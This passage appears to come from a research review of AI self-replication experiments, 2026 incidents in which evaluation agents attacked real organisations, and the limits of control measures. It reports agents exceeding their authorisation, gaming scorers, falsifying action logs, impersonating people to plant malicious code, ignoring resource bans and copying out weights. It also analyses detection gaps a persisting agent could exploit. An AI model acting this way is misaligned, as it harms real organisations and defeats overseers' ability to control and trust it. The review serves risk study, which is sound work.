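Air and colleagues tested later generations of copies with Qwen3.5-122B. After a successful run, they saved the compromised machine as the agent had left it, then used it as the attacker against a new target with a different weakness. The success rates for the three hops from one machine to the next were 19%, 9% and 6%, excluding refusals. If the hops were independent and the agent had one attempt at each, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

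The later copies took full control of their targets in 94% and 96% of runs, compared with 64% on the first hop, perhaps because the targets were easier. But of the runs that got that far, only 9% and 7% ended in a working copy, compared with 30% on the first hop. Air and colleagues say that failures at this stage usually came from transfers timing out or the model running out of room for its record of the task, "rather than capability limits". But running out of room does limit what an agent can do when nobody is there to restart it.

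The researchers also ran one chain without stopping between hops. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single set of instructions on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy passed the original instructions to the next. If every hop succeeded at this model's first-hop rate of 33%, a three-hop chain would succeed about 4% of the time. The run shows that an unattended chain is possible, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often such chains would succeed.

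*Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, stresses that the researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them weakly defended targets. It adds that people will give agents the same instructions outside a laboratory, which is a good reason not to dismiss the result. The choice of targets is the more serious limitation. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and have weaknesses an open-weight model can exploit. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, much less than the ten days companies typically take to detect an intruder, but that speed helps little if the agent can't find another suitable machine.

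### A worm on 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an agent could spread through a varied network. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 servers, workstations and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

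The worm's software directed it to find a weakness in a machine, take control of that machine and start another copy there, which would do the same. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and started copies on 20.4 (62%). The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The paper also reports that 73.8% of the network was exploited, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm identified on average.

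The agents had a lot of help. Every machine had at least one weakness, any machine could reach any other, and there was no antivirus software, active firewall or human defender. The researchers had also written tools for the parts of the copying that the model most often got wrong on its own. Other software gave the agents hacking guidance and passed stolen credentials between copies.

Guan and colleagues report success rates of 82% for identifying the weakness, 44% for taking control and 88% for starting a copy. If the 44% covers all attempts, each attempt had a 39% chance of producing a new copy. If it covers only attempts that had identified the right weakness, the chance was 32%. Even at 32%, six independent attempts would have a 90% chance of producing at least one copy.

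The worm's copies kept retrying for a week, but they took over well under 90% of the network. They compromised some machines quickly and failed many times on others. Retrying made up for much of the model's unreliability, but it helped less on machines where all the copies had the same weakness.

Most of the 20.4 copies also lacked the model itself. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, so the scaffolding on the rest had to send its requests to a model elsewhere. In the main runs, the researchers served the model to every copy from a shared pool of GPUs, because they didn't have enough for each simulated network. They tested installing a full model separately, and it worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The main result is therefore strong evidence that agents can spread their scaffolding, but the evidence that they can spread the model is weaker.

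This division also weakens the paper's claim that the worm has no single point of failure and that disabling "any subset" of compromised machines would not neutralise it. Copies can switch to another GPU machine when one fails, but they need at least one to reason. In a network with five GPU machines, defenders could concentrate on those five and on the machine where the attack started.

They would have had time to do so, because the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues warn that this may be optimistic because of the shared GPUs. Each target took hundreds of requests to the model. But unlike a conventional worm, this agent could learn about new flaws from public advisories supplied while it ran. On three extra machines with flaws disclosed after the model's training, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

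Several times, the agent also changed its own code after failing to break in or copy itself. The researchers had expected something like this and contained it from outside the machines it could control. They deliberately gave it no way to hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to find. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Page (2026) reports that not all experts think people should panic about the worm. Panic seems unwarranted for networks with working defences, which the experiment didn't include, but the result is hard to dismiss for the many small networks with almost none.

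### Smaller models on cheaper machines

An agent would have many more places to go if its model could run on ordinary devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They have in mind devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes.

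A model that can run on a device can't necessarily spread from it. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. In October 2026 the researchers projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small models that can replicate might be possible soon after.

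GLM-5.2 passed simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps, according to *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Small models that reach the same level would therefore still have to deal with those steps on real devices.

Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with its numbers doubling over days. Even so, if every copy survived and the number doubled every three days, one infected device would become 1,024 in a month. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, writes that the threat is less novel than it seems. Criminals have assembled large networks of hijacked cameras and routers for years without language models. But an AI replicator could work out how to use devices that its maker had never prepared it for. It would also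 have no central server for the authorities to seize.

Spreading exact copies would not improve the model itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that copied weights have no variation for natural selection to act on. Hintze got very small language models to reproduce by training their own offspring. The training introduced errors that later generations inherited, and selection improved the models. He found this method technically and economically infeasible for large models for now. A replicating agent could still change its instructions or code, as the Toronto worm did.

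### Agents that copied themselves unasked

Palisade explicitly told its agents to replicate. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a job in which copying themselves was one way to succeed. In one scenario, each agent ran an online service on a cluster, a group of computers that software manages as a unit. The agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. It could start more copies of itself to share the work, but the researchers didn't tell it to. They gave each model ten trials and counted how often it made more copies than the job required.

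More than half the models showed what the researchers call a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. Qwen2.5-72B made too many copies in every trial, 66 in total. GPT-4o made too many in only one trial, but its total was 38. If it made the usual two copies in each of the other nine trials, it made 20 in that one. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task every time with an average of two copies and never made too many.

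"Uncontrolled self-replication" is a strong term for this behaviour. The researchers had put the agents in charge of the cluster, and starting copies was the expected way to do the job. An agent that starts six copies when two are enough wastes resources, but in this scenario it had not broken into any system or left the cluster.

In a more troubling variation of the task, the instructions also forbade using the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini copied itself in two trials instead of nine. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the most restrained models in the standard test, still copied itself in all ten. This counts as perfectly safe on Zhang and colleagues' measure of excess copies, because the model never made more copies than the job needed. The two instructions conflicted, so the agent could hardly keep the service fast and obey the ban. But an agent that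 ignores a ban in order to finish its job can keep taking resources without any wish to survive.

A threat of shutdown did not increase copying in this scenario. With the threat, o4-mini copied itself in three trials and Qwen3-32B in nine, compared with ten for Qwen3-32B without it. Other experiments have found that models can try to escape under particular circumstances. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate without that training was 0.5%. As of December 2025, UK AISI had not seen a model spontaneously try to replicate in its tests.

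### What developers still have to measure

AI companies used to treat replication as a warning sign that could trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed it among the abilities that required a higher level of protection. In 2024 the company downgraded it to a checkpoint that didn't require that protection, and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds for that level, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it formally tracks to a research category. A high replication score would therefore no longer delay the release of an OpenAI model, or by itself require the higher level of protection at Anthropic.

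The change came while models were getting much better at replication. It may be defensible if a company thinks that measuring hacking ability or general autonomy would reveal the same danger earlier. But it also gives developers less reason to test replication from start to finish, and the Palisade results show how quickly the success rate can rise when models improve at their remaining weak steps. UK AISI still tracks replication, and describes the abilities as improving only in controlled, simplified environments.

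METR has also studied the related risk of agents running inside an AI company without permission. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) covers an assessment from February and March, which found that agents at AI companies could plausibly start a minimal deployment of this kind. Such an agent would already be close to the weights and GPUs that an outside copy has to find. This assessment describes the models of early 2026. METR ran a second one between August and October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

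### Laboratory and field conditions

The tests and the criminal cases leave out different things. The table compares them using the seven requirements for autonomous persistence.

| Requirement | Laboratory tests | Criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
| A model to run | Researchers supplied the weights or a shared model | Operators supplied access, often with stolen keys |
| Computing power | Targets had suitable GPUs, or copies shared the researchers' | Attackers ran models in hijacked cloud environments at least twice; the agents' part is unclear |
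| Money | Absent, or simulated | People handled most of it |
| Credentials | Researchers placed them where agents could find them | Agents stole thousands from real organisations |
| Ability to spread | Working copies over three hops; worm copies on 62% of a network | Access and backdoors spread; no documented chain of model copies |
| Survival after discovery | No defenders | Real defenders, but operators could repair the damage |
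| A goal that keeps the system going | Instructions that each copy passed on, or a job that made copying useful | Operators' instructions |

The planted credentials may have helped the agents less than it seems. Air and colleagues concede that web applications rarely store a server's login details as conveniently as theirs did, and that an attacker would normally have to move through more systems to find them. The agents in Unit 42's investigations did that routinely. The criminal cases therefore provide good evidence that agents can do the part the Palisade test made easiest.

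By contrast, the models UK AISI tested did best at obtaining money and computing power, but criminals left little of this work to their agents. The tests' use of simulated services may explain much of the difference, since there is less reason for a simulated payment processor to check for fraud than for a real one, and a simulated cloud provider doesn't cheat its customers. Agents have also had mixed results at running businesses.

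*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that must earn enough to cover their own costs. A person starts one file-sharing server, which then follows inherited economic settings to buy and set up others. The experiment used replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server rental market, so the agents had to pay bills, but their customers and suppliers were not real. File-sharing servers are also much cheaper than GPUs. The experiment suggests that the purchasing can be automated, but earning enough to run a large model remains harder.

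Laboratory results may also understate what agents can do. Palisade did not train any model for replication or adapt its scaffolding to a particular open-weight model, and the Toronto team used a small model from 2025. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. Repeating either experiment with current models would probably produce higher rates, at least on the same undefended targets.

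Better models don't make up for the lack of defenders in these tests, though. The Palisade agents and the Toronto worm didn't have to cope with reset credentials or closed accounts, and they had no operator to help them recover. Air and colleagues stopped their unattended chain while the last copy was still working, so they learned how quickly it could spread but not how long it would last against somebody trying to stop it.

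## Agents that broke in without a criminal operator

Criminals told their agents to break in, and Palisade's researchers told theirs to replicate, so neither kind of evidence shows what an agent would do unasked. Several incidents from 2026 come closer, because agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests, though, so people had told them to break into other systems.

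### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face break-in and concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Earlier reports had treated the break-in as an agent stealing the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first account, in which the models became "hyperfocused" on getting the test solution.

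The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into test software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from the internet and from each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

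Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on an improvised message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed that a second check would examine how they got the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check, so trying to fool it could not have improved their scores. The agents spent days trying, and on July 11 hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face for clues.

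METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scoring system, 66 mentioned a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not check these labels closely.

The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10. They then took control of parts of the company's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for other internal systems. They had already broken into an application a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into a user account at another, unnamed service.

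Their access to Hugging Face lasted about three days. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped abruptly, including all the leading coordinators METR identified. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. METR quotes three agents that noticed their access had failed. One thought about getting a new credential but decided to wait, another assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover, and a third told the others that its credential no longer worked.

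After losing access to Hugging Face, agents went back to attacking OpenAI's own systems and, over the next six days, gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the test runs. In late May, staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios reports that after an earlier alert on June 27, on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

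OpenAI had also wiped an earlier message board in the first week of July, while repairing an outage the agents had caused. Agents launched after the repair had built a new one by July 8, and the agent that started it didn't know of any earlier board. No agent had to survive the clean-up for the behaviour to return, because OpenAI was still running similar models on similar tasks.

### False identities in a British test

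UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case from the same month. The institute ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are rough because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

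That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI tools to run its code.

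The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The activity ran from July 25 to July 28, when a security monitor detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

The agents acquired little apart from their false accounts, but those accounts outlasted the run that created them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to reuse what it had set up. Later agents found and used that setup.

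### Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and the company found a fourth in August. A wider search of about 481 million records turned up no others as severe.

In all four cases, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a flag. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected by mistake. The fictional company in one test shared its name with a real one, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It took credentials, accessed several hundred rows of customer or business data, and deleted some records. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.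 In the case found later, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it before the library's security removed it about an hour later. One of the systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get into its database.

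Mythos 5 needed an account to publish the code. The account required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. To pay for a number, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, and it found a free email provider instead. Nobody had suggested that it look for money, but it sought only enough to pay for one step of its task.

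Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins, some of which dated from April. The agents probably lost access because the tests ended, not because anyone had discovered the agents.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Claude models used basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and got around restrictions on public data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. The article does not mention the models acquiring anything that would have helped them keep running. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern,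 2026) reports that the cases came from both tests and internal use, and that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These companies are probably typical. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency

An agent called ROME did something that looks much more like earning its own income. Alibaba's researchers were training it on programming and other computer tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers at first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting, then found that the alerts coincided with ROME's own sessions. ROME had opened a connection to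 an outside machine and used some of the GPUs provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, though neither was part of any task it had been given.

The case is weak evidence that an agent tried to become self-supporting, because there is no record of what ROME intended to do with the money. An agent that wanted to pay for its own computing power might well start by mining cryptocurrency, but the researchers didn't report how much ROME mined, for how long, or who could have spent the proceeds. They described the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely. ROME may also have been imitating people who break into servers, who often use them for mining.

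### Access for a task and access for survival

Credentials, computing power and money are useful for almost any difficult task, so an agent that seeks them isn't necessarily trying to survive. Better evidence of that would be an agent using them to keep running after its task was over, or to prevent somebody from shutting it down. No case here clearly shows either.

| Case | How long the agents had access | Attempts to continue after the task | What ended it |
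|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face | About three days | None reported to keep an agent running; agents left notes and reporting programs for others | Many agents stopped; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| OpenAI's agents in OpenAI's own systems | On and off from late May to July 19 | As above | OpenAI stopped the runs after an alert |
| UK AISI's test | No lasting access reported; activity over about three days | One agent left accounts that later agents used | Staff stopped the runs after an alert |
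| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Not reported; runs of 10–34 hours | None reported | Apparently the end of the test runs |
| Mythos 5 and the software library | Code public for about an hour; later access not reported | None reported | The library removed the code; the run ended |
| ROME | Not reported | Not reported | Researchers traced firewall alerts to the agent |

Some of OpenAI's agents acted against their own survival. They knew that submitting an answer would end their run, and a few left behind programs that would tell the other agents, after the run ended, how the scoring worked. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One with a large remaining budget hesitated before concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

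The work could continue without any particular agent. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and more budget left, which then coordinated hundreds of others. OpenAI's agents set up their own stored records without permission, whereas people had set up the records that let new sessions carry on in the GTG-10007 campaign. This is the strongest evidence in these cases of a project outlasting the agents that began it, but OpenAI was still launching all the agents and paying for the GPUs they ran on.

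The agents also obtained cloud credentials. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts and AI keys to run models at their victims' expense, but neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent using the credentials to set up a model of its own.

The agents showed this restraint after losing Hugging Face, a useful resource, and they might respond differently to a threat to their own operation. Many had budgets that let them run for days, and none is known to have faced a threat of permanent shutdown or retraining, so they had little reason to look for another place to run.

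### Whether the agents knew their targets were real

OpenAI's agents often recognized that they were exceeding their authorization. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts it checked for this, METR found no agent that had concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task. Yet of the agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

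A few agents refused. One decided that the others' activity was malicious and did not take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering. But METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

Some agents came to accept permission from other agents. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then received a message from another agent telling it to go ahead within six minutes. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised anything.

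The Claude cases are harder to judge because the instructions contained a false statement. In July, Anthropic argued that the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. It later withdrew much of that argument, writing in a longer assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The change followed experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model's belief that it was in a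 simulation therefore seems to have come partly from its pursuit of the task, though it is unclear whether it "knew" better in any stronger sense.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the test covered it. When Anthropic reran parts of the attack with clues that nobody had authorised it, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The internal research model did stop, but this is less reassuring than it first appeared because that model continued the attack in most reruns.

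UK AISI has not established what its agents understood, and its analysis so far is mixed on when they realised that their actions affected real people.

The written reasoning in all of these cases is imperfect evidence because it may not include everything that influenced the model. METR also relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign of deception by the model, but they weren't confident they would have noticed it.

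### The dispute over "rogue"

Scientific American has described the Hugging Face incident in two ways. One headline was *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, while *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended. The disagreement is partly about the word "rogue" and partly about whether the main failure was in the models or in the tests.

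OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". Quartz (2026) reports that Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, saw it as illustrating the real-world risks of misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. The best evidence for this view is that the agents recognised a limit, went past it, and told nobody. Some also learned to falsify the records of their actions, which METR found in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. However, all the examples METR saw were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring system rather than people.

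People who see these incidents as cases of badly contained software can point to the test conditions. The developers had told the agents to hack and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI's agents also had impossible tasks. The company later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that the Claude models hadn't decided to break out and had received false information about where they were. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task.

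Some commentators suspected that the companies were showing off, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe of the British institute, which has no model to sell. It also seems unlikely of OpenAI, which paused some of its training after the incident and still had its largest planned run on hold in late August.

Poor containment explains how the agents reached real systems, and the test conditions probably explain much of why so many of them attacked. Neither explains why an agent continued after noticing it was out of bounds. The containment explanation fits the British case especially poorly, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Faulty instructions led some of its agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its limits, but others went beyond the limits even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

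OpenAI's agents were rogue between July 8 and July 19, if "rogue" means outside anyone's control, when they were acting against OpenAI's restrictions and OpenAI didn't understand what they were doing. But they had not fully escaped, in Sourbut's terms, because their models were still running on computers that OpenAI could switch off. OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day it recognised the problem.

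## What ended the operations, and what control measures assume

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its own computers. Nobody had that option in the criminal cases. An AI company could close an attacker's account and a victim could lock the attacker out, but each controlled only part of the operation.

### How the operations ended

Public reports mention account bans more often than any other ending. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the activity in every case in its September 2026 report, and it mentions banning accounts that belonged to the ShinyHunters affiliates and to GTG-10007, the group based in Changsha. Bans come up so often partly because Anthropic wrote the public reports. A company can report only the operations it notices, so these cases can't show what share of operations a provider catches.

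| Operation | What stopped or interrupted it | Time to detection, where public |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic banned accounts over ten days | Start date not public |
| GTG-50029 | Anthropic disrupted it, by means it doesn't specify | The campaign lasted about a month |
| GTG-50014 | Anthropic banned accounts | One stolen AI key worked for about three weeks |
| GTG-10007 | Anthropic banned accounts | Not public |
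| GTG-20006 | Anthropic disrupted its use of Claude | At least five months of AI-assisted work |
| Attempt on Perplexity | Perplexity's own defences | 5–9 days from the first accounts to the alert |
| Six-hour credential harvest | No known end | Not public |
| System that attacked from security updates | No known end; Google found the server | Not public |

"Disrupted" can mean much less than "ended". A ban on Claude accounts stops the agents that use Claude, but it doesn't remove a foothold from a victim's network or stop the operator from using another company's model. GTG-1002 had apparently passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, who may not have needed Claude. After banning GTG-10007's accounts, Anthropic added monitoring to catch related activity, so it evidently thought the group might come back.

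Attackers' carelessness exposed several operations. Google and Perplexity each found an attacker's server open to the internet, and Perplexity used what it found to warn two other companies. It isn't clear whether anyone took either server offline.

Arrests are rare in these cases. IBTimes UK's *Convicted Hacker Umbreon Arrested on Suspicion of Aiding ShinyHunters* (2026) reports that Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old Amsterdam man in September. No public evidence connects him to the AI-assisted intrusions, and ShinyHunters claimed to have hacked the FBI at about the same time. Arrests would also do little against a rogue AI, unless it depended on human helpers.

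In the cases with public dates, detection took days or weeks, while the theft often took hours. Perplexity's alert came five to nine days after the attacker created the first accounts, long enough for 20 to 36 six-hour credential harvests.

An agent trying to persist would benefit from that gap. It could keep running even if it was eventually detected, as long as it stole a replacement for each account or machine before losing the old one.

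### What control depends on

Most plans for controlling an AI system assume that the provider can see what its model is doing, that somebody can revoke the model's access to what it needs, that cloud companies know who their customers are, that model weights stay secure, and that someone acts on warnings.

GTG-1002 is decent evidence that providers can see misuse. The operators got around Claude's safeguards, but Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity was so sustained. Providers can also see activity that victims can't. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that the group researched vulnerabilities and developed exploits inside Anthropic's service, where the victims' security teams couldn't see this work. It says the same of reconnaissance, but that seems overstated, because Claude scanned the victims' own systems and their security teams could in principle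 have noticed.

Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, though, and someone using a stolen key looks like the customer who owns it. The company sometimes needs outside help. It identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group.

Revoking access stopped some of OpenAI's agents, which waited after Hugging Face locked them out. Criminals with a supply of replacement keys were harder to stop. GTG-50029 ran for a month on stolen keys, and Anthropic describes reseller networks that keep bringing in new stolen keys as the old ones run out. Cancelling a stolen key can also hurt the customer it belongs to, whose software may depend on it, so providers have some reason to hesitate.

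The cases give little support to the assumption that cloud companies know their customers. GTG-50020 had an automated system that got accounts through identity checks, and Perplexity, which faces much the same problem, linked more than 40 disposable accounts to one attack. In Anthropic's tests, sign-up requirements obstructed Mythos 5 only until it found a service with fewer requirements. Even a perfect identity check would not stop an attacker from hijacking a legitimate customer's account, and some attackers did run models in hijacked cloud environments.

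None of these cases involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. GTG-50020's failure to reach an unreleased Claude model is encouraging, but the criminal was trying to use the model, not copy it, so the failure is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects the weights. Developers also have more than one file to guard. Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, along with versions saved along the way.

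An agent inside an AI company might not need to copy the weights elsewhere, because the small unauthorised deployments that METR thought plausible in early 2026 would run on the company's own machines. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), agents didn't yet have the means to make such deployments highly robust, but METR expected their plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. Any of the four participants (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) could have left the exercise without METR announcing it, so this evidence comes from companies that were willing to let an outsider examine them.

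People acted on some warnings quickly and on others slowly. Perplexity warned the two other companies within two days of its alert. OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after an alert in June and stopped the runs about three weeks later.

Governments might be slower still, because they would reasonably want to know who was responsible before accusing another country. *Infinite Potential*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in shaping the international response was to work out who was behind the attack. If officials waited to find out which country was responsible and none was, the agents would have that time to spread.

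### A copy that runs on open weights

An agent that runs an open-weight model on a hijacked or rented machine sends no requests to AI companies, so they can't monitor it or revoke its access to the model. Securing the weights doesn't help with that model either, since anyone can download them, but it still matters for stronger models that developers haven't released.

Cutting off the internet may not stop such a copy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* points out that a copy with the full weights survives in a local network with no outside connection. The copy would have trouble earning money or spreading beyond that network, but it could wait there for a connection to be restored.

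The remaining controls are over hardware. Whoever owns the GPUs can switch them off, but this depends on a cloud company knowing its customer or an owner noticing unexpected use, and then acting. Shutting down a server stops the copy of the AI on it, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) overstates the case when it argues that shutdowns become ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. Containing the AI depends on people finding and shutting down servers faster than it can reach new ones.

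One reason for optimism, according to Barnett, is that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. A government that wanted to search most of the world's AI computing power would therefore know which sites to check first. But the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and a copy of a model needs only a few to run. Open weights also shift the job of noticing misuse from AI companies to whoever owns the hardware. A handful of AI companies have teams for this, but the owner of a small GPU cluster may have nobody who regularly checks what is running on it.

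### Two botnets

Police and security companies have spent decades trying to remove software that keeps running on other people's machines. The closest older examples are botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely.

Emotet began in 2014 as malware for stealing bank details, and its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two suspected operators. The infected computers then connected to servers that the police controlled, and in April a police update removed the malware from those computers. Emotet returned in November, when criminals used another botnet, TrickBot, to install it on new machines.

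A rogue AI that needed expensive hardware might be vulnerable to the same kind of takedown. If it ran its model on a few GPU machines and only its scaffolding on thousands of ordinary computers, seizing the GPU machines would stop all of it from reasoning, much as losing its servers stopped Emotet from receiving orders. Emotet's return is a less exact parallel, because it depended on some of the people behind it still being free and having another network to use. To return, a rogue AI would need at least one working copy somewhere, or a person willing to start it again. If its weights were public, it wouldn't need to save them, but something would still have to download and run them.

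The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, which regularly checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked those addresses. This largely cut off the worm's creators, who eventually abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and that national programmes to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

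Conficker shows that software can survive for years with nobody directing it and many people trying to remove it. It could do so because it used almost none of its hosts' computing resources, and a small program on a neglected office computer gives the owner little reason to investigate. A model that occupies four GPUs takes up $192 worth of computing a day at the illustrative rental price used earlier, and somebody usually wants those GPUs for something else. Conficker is therefore a better guide to a dormant foothold, or to a future small model on a cheap device, than to a large model in a data centre.

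Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, suggest cryptojacking as a closer precedent for stolen computing power. In cryptojacking, hackers use other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. Like running a model, mining uses computing power that the owner may notice or have to pay for. Criminals still find it worthwhile, which suggests that owners often don't notice soon enough.

### METR's argument about dispersed agents

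METR's 2024 work on rogue replication argued that authorities might fail to shut down a large population of AI agents trying to evade them. In this scenario, the agents are more capable than those of 2024, and their weights get out through theft, release or escape. The agents earn money, partly through crime, use it to get more GPUs, and then spread across many small, hidden groups of machines. If finding one group doesn't reveal the others, the authorities have to find nearly all of them, because the survivors can use their income to rebuild.

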